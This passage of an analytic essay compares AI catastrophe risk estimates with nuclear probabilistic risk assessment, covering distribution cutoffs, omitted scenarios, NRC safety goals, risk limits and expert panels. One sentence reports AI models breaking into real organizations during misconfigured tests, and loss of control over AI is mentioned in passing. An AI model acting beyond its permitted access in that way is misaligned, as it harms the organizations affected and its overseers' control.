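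*Statistics of Extremes for the Insurance Industry* (2025) explains that a Pareto curve without a cutoff gives some probability to impossible losses, such as fire damage greater than the value of the buildings. Statisticians can test for a limit by assuming there is none and rejecting that assumption if the largest recorded losses fall off too quickly. The test needs records of losses near the limit, which are unavailable for AI catastrophes. Insurers also write limits into their policies, but these cap only what the insurer pays. The victims bear the rest, so a model of harm to society can't use the policy limit as its cutoff.

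### Cutoffs in the AI studies

*An Artificial Intelligence Value at Risk Approach* (2025) shows how easily a cutoff can change the meaning of a result. Its example estimates what a company could lose if someone corrupted the data behind a ranking algorithm. Because the simulated losses were unstable at the extremes, the paper keeps only those between the 10th and 90th percentiles, then reports a "worst annual loss" of $81,589 at the 95% level. The 95th percentile of the remaining losses is only the 86th percentile of all of them, so the company should expect a larger loss about one year in seven, rather than one in 20.

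SaferAI's cyber models use bounded curves for every estimate. Murray and colleagues chose them partly because they exclude impossible values, such as a probability above 100%. For damage, however, the PERT distribution also excludes values that are extreme but possible. Suppose an expert's best guess is 1 and the 95th percentile is 100. A PERT curve that starts near zero and fits these answers ends at about 220 and has a mean of 37. A lognormal curve with the same peak and 95th percentile has a lower mean, about 26, but a 1.5% chance of exceeding 220. The bounded curve therefore doesn't necessarily underestimate average damage, but it assigns zero probability to anything above 220, which is a serious defect in a study of catastrophes.

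For simplicity, the same models measure harm only in dollars, though Murray and colleagues acknowledge that attacks on critical infrastructure can kill people. Two of their nine scenarios involve sabotage of such infrastructure. If an attack cut power to hospitals, the resulting deaths would not add to the total unless an analyst assigned them a dollar value. Righetti's headline results, by contrast, count deaths but not illness or economic damage.

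The death tolls in Righetti's model also depend on how he treats the largest epidemics. For known viruses, he uses an average of 2.5 million deaths and a 90% range from 100,000 to 10 million. A lognormal curve with that range has a mean of 2.7 million, close to his average. For the scenario in which AI helps find more dangerous viruses, his average is 10 million and the range extends to 100 million. A lognormal curve with this wider range has a mean of about 29 million, but discarding every toll above 100 million lowers the mean to 9.8 million, almost exactly his average. Whether or not he intended a cutoff, expected deaths in this scenario would be nearly three times as high without one.

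The evidence about the largest epidemics conflicts. One of Righetti's sources found that epidemics since 1600 follow a Pareto distribution. Another revised that analysis, partly by removing the tail of epidemics with a billion deaths. The forecasters Righetti surveyed, especially the subject experts, thought human-caused epidemics with more than 100 million deaths were far less likely than the historical data implied. They may be right that a virus this deadly is hard to design, but a future AI system could make it easier.

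More capable AI may also make the tail heavier. Murray and colleagues compared the shapes of the distributions for ransomware against small companies by subtracting each distribution's median and dividing by the width of its middle half. The human experts' distribution became more heavy-tailed as the assumed AI became more capable. The researchers think this is because nobody had yet observed AI at the most capable level, which made its effects harder to estimate.

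The language model's estimates showed no such pattern, and their relative uncertainty was lowest at the capability level of late-2025 AI. The spread in dollars generally grew with capability across the nine scenarios, but a distribution can widen without becoming more heavy-tailed. Because the language model supplied most of the study's estimates, the published results probably understate the chance of extreme damage from more capable AI.

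### What is missing from the list?

A cutoff removes extreme outcomes from the scenarios that analysts consider. Analysts also leave out the scenarios they did not think of, so participants in the 2026 workshop saw many current methods as giving only lower bounds on the total risk. Jackson and colleagues add that nobody has an objective test of when a set of scenarios is large enough, even for cyberattacks, where good classifications exist. The totals may not even be lower bounds, because the estimates for the listed scenarios may be too high. If those scenarios account for half of the true risk and their estimates are three times too high, the total will be 50% too high despite the omissions.

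SaferAI's method is particularly hard to apply to new kinds of attack because it starts from a baseline without AI. If amateur hackers never attack uranium-processing plants today, the baseline is zero, and multiplying it by any increase still gives zero. Murray and colleagues say estimating such attacks from nothing is a different task, and that attacks nobody has imagined would need a different approach altogether.

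Nuclear engineers have spent decades looking for initiating events they might have missed. They check lists from earlier studies and reports of failures at other plants, and go through each system asking what would happen if it failed. They also use a master logic diagram to work backward from the harm. Radioactivity from the core can escape in large amounts only if something damages the fuel and breaches the barriers around it. Fuel overheats only if it produces more heat than the plant removes. Engineers break these conditions down into causes until they reach specific faults.

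Engineers then drop events that seem too rare to matter, but the risks from these events can add up. If they drop 200 events that each occur just under once in 10 million reactor-years, they could leave out up to one accident in 50,000 reactor-years. That is about a third of the total meltdown frequency in the *Reactor Safety Study*.

Accidents and near misses still revealed gaps in risk analyses. The Browns Ferry fire broke out seven months after the draft of the *Reactor Safety Study*, and analysts later found fire to be one of the largest risks at many plants. In 2002, workers at Davis-Besse discovered that boric acid had eaten almost through the steel lid of the reactor vessel, a kind of damage that plant risk models had not included. At Fukushima, an earthquake cut off outside power and the resulting tsunami flooded the backup generators. Analysts had mostly treated earthquakes and floods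 as separate hazards.

This history suggests that Jackson and colleagues overstate the contrast with AI when they write that nuclear failures can be clearly specified and bounded. Nuclear engineers have a stronger advantage, which is that even an unlisted event usually has to cause a familiar failure before it does great harm. All three events caused or threatened a loss of cooling, so a portable pump would help whatever the cause. Some AI catastrophes may have a similar bottleneck. Every deliberate epidemic has to spread from person to person, for example, so early detection could help against attacks that nobody listed. There is no agreed equivalent for loss of control over AI.

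### Classifications and an "other" category

Like a master logic diagram, the hazard classification by Wisakanto and colleagues divides broad categories into specific hazards. An assessor who works through it may notice dangers that a list of familiar attacks would miss. But nothing guarantees that the categories cover every route to harm from AI, whereas physics guarantees that a reactor's fuel overheats only when heat production exceeds heat removal. Wisakanto and colleagues call a complete list impossible and describe their method as sampling. They leave the lowest levels open for assessors to extend, and they let categories overlap so that fewer hazards fall between them. Because of this overlap, the results for different categories should not be added up, since the same hazard could be counted more than once.

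Two teams could estimate how many scenarios they have both missed with a method ecologists use to count animals. Suppose one team independently lists 40 scenarios, another lists 30, and 20 appear on both lists. The second team found half of the first team's scenarios, so its 30 are probably about half of all scenarios, which suggests a total of 60. The two lists together contain 50, leaving about ten that neither team found. The true total is probably higher, because both teams will tend to find the obvious scenarios and miss the obscure ones.

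Even a good count of missing scenarios does not give their frequency. Wisakanto and colleagues recommend allowing an ample buffer for unforeseen dangers, but an analyst must still decide how large to make it. The buffer can go in Kaplan and Garrick's "other" category, and years without an unlisted catastrophe provide some evidence about its size. If the rate is steady, then after T such years an analyst can be about 95% confident that it is below 3/T, because at that rate the chance of seeing no catastrophes would be exp(−3), or about 5%. For the four years since chatbots came into wide use, the limit is 0.75 catastrophes a year, which is too high to be useful. AI has also changed too much in those years for the rate to be steady.

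Panels could instead estimate what share of the total frequency their scenarios cover, then divide the scenarios' combined frequency by that share. If the scenarios covered a tenth of the total, the estimate would rise tenfold. Panels could then check new incidents against the previous year's list to measure how often incidents fall outside it. In 2026, for example, AI models broke into real organizations during misconfigured tests. None of SaferAI's nine scenarios would have covered these break-ins, because each begins with a human attacker. Counting such incidents would reveal little about severity, though, since the worst unlisted event could do more harm than all the listed ones together.

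## Who should run the panels, and what can be decided on their numbers?

American nuclear regulators have had a numerical benchmark for reactor core damage since 1990, but they do not license a plant simply because its estimate is below the benchmark. They considered the estimates too uncertain for that, although they had far more data than anyone has on AI catastrophes.

### Safety goals for reactors

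The NRC's 1986 safety goals set the acceptable risk from nuclear plants at 0.1% of the other risks that people face. Nobody could confirm from health records that a plant met this goal, because the extra deaths would be too few to notice. The NRC therefore uses the frequencies of two events that happen earlier in an accident. Core damage frequency substitutes for the risk of dying of cancer years later, and the frequency of a large early release of radioactivity for the risk of dying soon after the accident.

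*SECY-89-102* (Chilk, 1990) records how the NRC's commissioners wanted their staff to use the safety goals. The commissioners called a core damage frequency below 1 in 10,000 per reactor-year "a very useful subsidiary benchmark". A fleet of 100 reactors that just met this benchmark would have one core damage accident per century on average. The commissioners applauded companies designing new reactors for aiming for 1 in 100,000, but refused to make that a requirement.

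The commissioners also refused to make any PRA result a condition for a license, because the uncertainties were still too large. A plant must provide "adequate protection" whatever the cost, and the NRC presumes that it does if it complies with the regulations. The safety goals help the staff decide whether to add or change regulations for all plants. The commissioners also warned that safety depends heavily on how well people run a plant, which a PRA cannot easily quantify.

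Regulators call a decision "risk-informed" when PRA is only one of the grounds for it. NRC's *An Approach for Using Probabilistic Risk Assessment in Risk-Informed Decisions* (2018), usually known as Regulatory Guide 1.174, covers owners who want to change their plant's licensing basis. The change must comply with the regulations, unless the owner requests an exemption. It must also preserve defense in depth (several layers of protection) and leave sufficient safety margins. Any increase in risk must be small, and the owner must monitor the effects afterward.

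The invented reactor from the first section shows why the fixed rules matter. Suppose its owner wants to remove one of the two emergency pumps. The frequency of meltdowns after a pipe break would rise from about 1 in 900,000 to about 1 in 90,000 per reactor-year. If pipe breaks were the only danger, the plant would still be well within the benchmark. But if the remaining pump broke, the reactor would have no emergency cooling, so the proposal would probably fail on defense in depth.

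The NRC acknowledges it could have allowed larger increases in risk. It chose the stricter policy because the estimates are uncertain and new safety problems keep appearing, even in a mature industry.

In 2026 the NRC introduced Part 53, a set of licensing rules for new reactors that relies more on PRA. Applicants propose their own risk measures and targets (K&L Gates, *Navigating Nuclear What Part 53 Previews for Future Rulemakings*, 2026), but they must still keep radiation doses below a fixed limit in certain standard accidents and show defense in depth (Morgan Lewis, *NRC Launches Fresh Licensing Framework for New Reactors*, 2026). The Breakthrough Institute's *Part 53* criticizes the NRC for still not defining "safe enough".

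British regulators come closer to a numerical limit. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler et al., 2024) reports that they consider a risk of death to a member of the public unacceptable above 1 in 10,000 a year and broadly acceptable below 1 in a million a year. Between the two, operators typically have to keep reducing the risk until the cost of doing more would be "grossly disproportionate" to the benefit.

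### What AI rules ask for

Companies can sign the European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI to commit themselves to particular safety practices. Developers of the most advanced models who sign it agree to model and estimate "systemic" risks. Jackson and colleagues point out in their workshop paper that the code calls for "state of the art" methods without defining them, and that experts do not agree on what they are. A reviewer therefore has no settled standard for rejecting a poor estimate.

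California's SB 53 defines catastrophic risk using thresholds of 50 deaths or $1 billion in damages, and requires developers to publish assessments of such risks and plans for reducing them. The thresholds do not limit the expected harm or its probability. One developer might put the chance of such an event at 1 in 10 a year and another at 1 in 10,000. Both would have a catastrophic risk to assess, but neither could use the definition to decide whether that chance is acceptable.

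Companies' frameworks mostly describe what AI systems can do. The Berkeley proposal by Jackson and colleagues compares the cyber thresholds that developers had published by 2025. OpenAI's highest level was an AI that could find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended critical systems without human help. Google DeepMind's threshold was an AI that helped with major attacks enough to cause "additional expected harm at severe scale", which refers to risk without quantifying it. Cohere, Naver and Nvidia acknowledged cyber risk but specified no threshold. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) gives one developer a score of 0% for quantifying the risk it would tolerate, because its framework refers only to "severe public safety risks".

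Some companies do use a dollar figure, such as the $100 billion of additional damage mentioned earlier, but they still have to specify what it measures. A 10% chance of $1 trillion in damage has the same expected cost as a certain loss of $100 billion, but a company might want to treat the two differently.

### Should there be a numerical limit?

A capability threshold for hacking and another for biology may allow very different amounts of risk without anyone noticing. Koessler and colleagues argue that limits expressed in deaths or dollars would make the two comparable. A company that sets its limit before estimating the risk will also find it harder to decide afterward that whatever level it found is acceptable. Regulators who set such a limit would not have to prescribe particular safeguards, which might soon be outdated.

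Koessler and colleagues consider unreliable estimates the main objection to risk limits. Another objection is that a limit gives companies a reason to produce low estimates, which they can do without lying. In Righetti's bioterrorism model, for example, the harm AI adds each year has a median of about $100 billion and a mean of over $400 billion, so a company could report whichever figure suited it. Regulators therefore have to specify whether a limit applies to the median or the mean, as the NRC did when it proposed a limit on the mean frequency of large releases.

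Koessler and colleagues suggest asking different people about different steps, so that nobody can steer the overall estimate. This would make deliberate bias harder, but it would also remove a safeguard, because experts who estimate only one step cannot see what the combined answers imply and correct their own, as nuclear panelists can. Analysts also could not draw all their values from one expert at a time, as SaferAI does to keep rival views of an attack separate.

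A limit must also have a clear scope. American rules for rocket launches set a separate limit of 30 in a million for each of three risks: explosive debris, toxic gas and blast. Regulators later replaced these with a single limit of 100 in a million for all three combined, about the same total. If AI rules limited each scenario separately, a developer could meet them by dividing one dangerous scenario into several. The period a limit covers also matters, because a limit on harm within 12 months could miss a biological attack that takes years to prepare.

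Setting the limit is a moral and political choice about how to value lives, future generations and the benefits of AI. Koessler and colleagues argue that companies already make this choice implicitly whenever they release a model. That is a good reason to debate the limit in public, but it does not make the estimates more reliable.

They conclude that risk limits should inform decisions without determining them, mainly by helping companies set capability thresholds. The survey of forecasters by Parry and colleagues shows how this could work. The forecasters' median estimate of the annual risk of a major outbreak was 0.3% if 5% of novices using AI succeeded in a laboratory trial, and 1.3% if half did. If society would accept a risk of at most 0.5%, a company would need stronger safeguards once about 15% of novices succeeded.

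The uncertainty remains when a company converts a risk limit into a capability threshold. If the forecasters' estimates were three times too high, the risk would be acceptable even with half of all novices succeeding, but if they were three times too low, it would be unacceptable with only 5% succeeding. The company can measure novices' success rate fairly precisely, but it could still set the threshold too high or too low.

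The Berkeley researchers want quantitative thresholds so that people can tell when AI is approaching one, but they do not propose a specific limit. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026) warns that new AI safety practices may undermine established risk management, in which organizations decide what risk is acceptable before they analyze it. The paper deliberately leaves the solutions to others.

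Another difficulty in copying the nuclear approach is that an AI company would have fewer safeguards if it relied on a wrong estimate. When the estimate for a reactor is wrong, the reactor's margins and backup systems may still prevent harm. Touzet and colleagues examined five industries, including nuclear power and aviation, and found that all of them combine fixed safety requirements with probabilities. They recommend the same for AI but note that developers understand too little about how their models work to give comparable guarantees.

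### How accurate must an estimate be?

In the workshop that Jackson and colleagues describe, participants thought the evidence a risk model needs depends on how it is used. Similarly, NRC staff judge whether a PRA is acceptable for a particular application. The table applies this idea to four decisions about AI.

| Decision | What the estimate has to get right | Can current panels support it? |
|---|---|---|
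| Rank safeguards against the same attack | Which safeguard reduces the risk more | Often |
| Choose which evaluations to run | Which unknowns could change the decision | Often |
| Support a safety case | The particular claim in the argument | Sometimes |
| Permit a release | An upper limit on the total risk | Not by themselves |

If one safeguard stops half of AI-assisted ransomware attacks and another that costs the same stops a fifth, the first is better whether there are 10 criminal groups or 100. But a company choosing between a safeguard against ransomware and one against epidemics needs estimates of both risks, and a tenfold error in either estimate could change which one looks better.

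An evaluation is worth running if its possible results would lead to different decisions. The laboratory trial in the earlier example meets this standard because the forecasters' estimates varied more than fourfold depending on the result. Another written biology test might not be worth running if the best AI systems already score above most experts.

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. Jackson and colleagues see risk models as a source of evidence for such arguments. A developer can test a claim that monitoring stops nine tenths of attempted misuse without knowing how many people would attempt it. But to show that the total remaining risk is below some limit, the developer needs to estimate it.

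Approving a model's release is the most demanding use, because an estimate that covers only some of the scenarios cannot show that the total is low enough. It could still justify a refusal. Suppose the limit is 1 catastrophe in 1,000 years. If the listed scenarios alone add up to 1 in 200 years, the total is already over the limit, and any scenario the analysts missed would raise it further. If the listed scenarios add up to only 1 in 5,000 years, the missing ones could still push the total over the limit. Even a refusal requires some confidence that the estimates for the listed scenarios are not too high.

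### Stating ignorance without a probability

Lohn (2026), a researcher at the Center for Security and Emerging Technology in Washington, argues in *Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk* that a single probability hides how little anyone knows. "P(doom)" is slang for the probability that AI causes a catastrophe. Lohn imagines someone who has seen only three sides of a six-sided die, one with a star and two blank.

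That person knows that at least one of the six sides has a star and that at most four do. Lohn calls 1/6 the Belief in a star, meaning the strength of the evidence for it, and 4/6 the Plausibility, which is 1 minus the strength of the evidence against it. Someone who had to state a probability might say 1/3, because one of the three visible sides has a star.

Lohn describes an expert's view of a catastrophe in the same way. Let C be the expert's certainty that it will happen, N the certainty that it will not, and I the expert's ignorance, with the three adding up to one. Then

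Belief = C, Plausibility = C + I, and probability = C / (C + N).

An expert who gives a probability of 25% might know a lot and consider a catastrophe unlikely (C = 0.25, N = 0.75, I = 0). Another expert who gives 25% might know almost nothing (C = 0.001, N = 0.003, I = 0.996), in which case Belief is 0.1% and Plausibility is 99.7%.

This could also clarify disagreements. In one study that Lohn cites, a group of skeptics put the chance of an existential catastrophe from AI at 0.1% and a concerned group put it at 25%. In principle, both groups could have the same Belief, 0.05%, and differ only in how much evidence they saw against a catastrophe. Nobody had asked the groups for their Beliefs, but Lohn suspects that those differed too.

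How analysts combine experts' judgments matters as much here as it does for probabilities. Lohn gives an example of two independent experts, one 15% certain of a catastrophe and the other 20% certain. The table shows the combined result under Yager's rule, which counts any conflict between them as ignorance.

| What the experts think about the rest | Belief | Plausibility |
|---|---|---|
| They do not know | 32% | 100% |
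| They are certain there will be no catastrophe | 3% | 32% |
| As in the second row, but the analyst considers each expert only 30% reliable | 7.6% | 59% |

In the first row, Belief rises above either expert's figure because each expert contributes new evidence and neither has evidence against. Combining figures this way would be a mistake for most AI panels, whose members have read many of the same papers. Lohn recommends a method closer to averaging when experts judge the same evidence. Lohn acknowledges that the rules can give paradoxical results, and that experts may be less accurate with these quantities because they have practiced less with them.

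The conversion to a probability assumes that what an expert hasn't seen resembles what they have seen, which is a strong assumption when they have seen almost nothing. A forecaster could instead start from how often comparable events have happened.

Lohn advises policymakers to keep asking for probabilities, but also to ask how strong the evidence is for an outcome and how strong it is against it. The answers would help them decide where to fund research and when to monitor a danger more closely, but would be much less useful for deciding whether to release a model. For a new and poorly understood danger, Plausibility is close to 100% and Belief is close to zero, so a limit on Plausibility would block almost every release and a limit on Belief almost none. Policymakers would also need a frequency to compare a safeguard's cost with the harm it prevents.

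### Who should choose, inform and review the experts?

The owner of a nuclear plant calculates its accident frequency in a probabilistic risk assessment (PRA), and the regulator, the NRC, judges the calculation. The Union of Concerned Scientists, a group critical of the industry, objected that the NRC had set no minimum standards for PRAs and that their results were too optimistic. That criticism is partly out of date, because the NRC now endorses national standards for PRAs, with its own exceptions, and its staff can examine a PRA in more depth.

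Touzet and colleagues outline a similar arrangement for AI, in which developers model the risk, independent experts audit the model, and regulators compare the result with limits set in advance. Some workshop participants also wanted developers to produce at least a basic risk model, which outsiders would check against independent information. Neither companies nor governments know enough to assess the risk alone. Koessler and colleagues point out that companies know what their models can do and how people use them, while governments have intelligence about attackers and weak defenses.

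According to Jackson and colleagues, an organization should not work for a developer and later audit it. They list random assignment of evaluators as a possible way to limit conflicts of interest. Similar safeguards could apply to panels. Developers could pay into a common fund, and a separate body could choose the experts, so that no company chose the panel it paid for. The payments would have to be compulsory, or a company could withdraw its money after an unwelcome estimate. Developers' own staff could still present data, as resource experts do in seismic studies.

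A panel does not always need access to an unreleased model. If its members estimate the risk at several levels of model ability, as SaferAI's did, a smaller group with access can test the model and use those estimates to find the risk at its level. The company's secrets then stay within that group. However, the panel would not learn about anything the tests failed to measure, such as a new kind of attack, unless the group had permission to report it.

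The NRC's policy is that the data behind a PRA should be publicly available where appropriate. Full publication would be more dangerous for estimates about AI-assisted attacks, because attackers could use the estimates for each step to see where AI helps most. Workshop participants favored publishing the general findings and giving the details only to trusted technical bodies. They thought the structure of a risk model was often more useful to others than its numbers, and less sensitive.

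Keeping the numbers secret stops readers from finding mistakes like the inconsistent values in Righetti's report. If the public sees only the conclusions, the trusted reviewers have to repeat the whole calculation.

Companies may also keep quiet about a danger they have not yet fixed, for fear of lawsuits. The workshop paper therefore recommends legal protection for those who report risks in good faith. Participants pointed to NASA's Aviation Safety Reporting System, which lets the aviation industry share safety data without giving it directly to its regulator.

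Several teams would produce risk models, so someone would have to compare them. Participants liked the example of the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, which draws on many independent models, but noted that its need for consensus leaves it open to pressure from governments that prefer low estimates. AI companies would have a similar interest in low estimates. A smaller body might work faster, though it could have more trouble gaining trust and access to information.

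The NRC decides whether to accept a seismic study even after its reviewers have signed their closure letter, and it can refuse an owner's request if the analysis is inadequate. The workshop's recommendations would give AI panels independent reviewers, but not the power to stop a release after a bad review. Lawmakers would have to give that power to a regulator.
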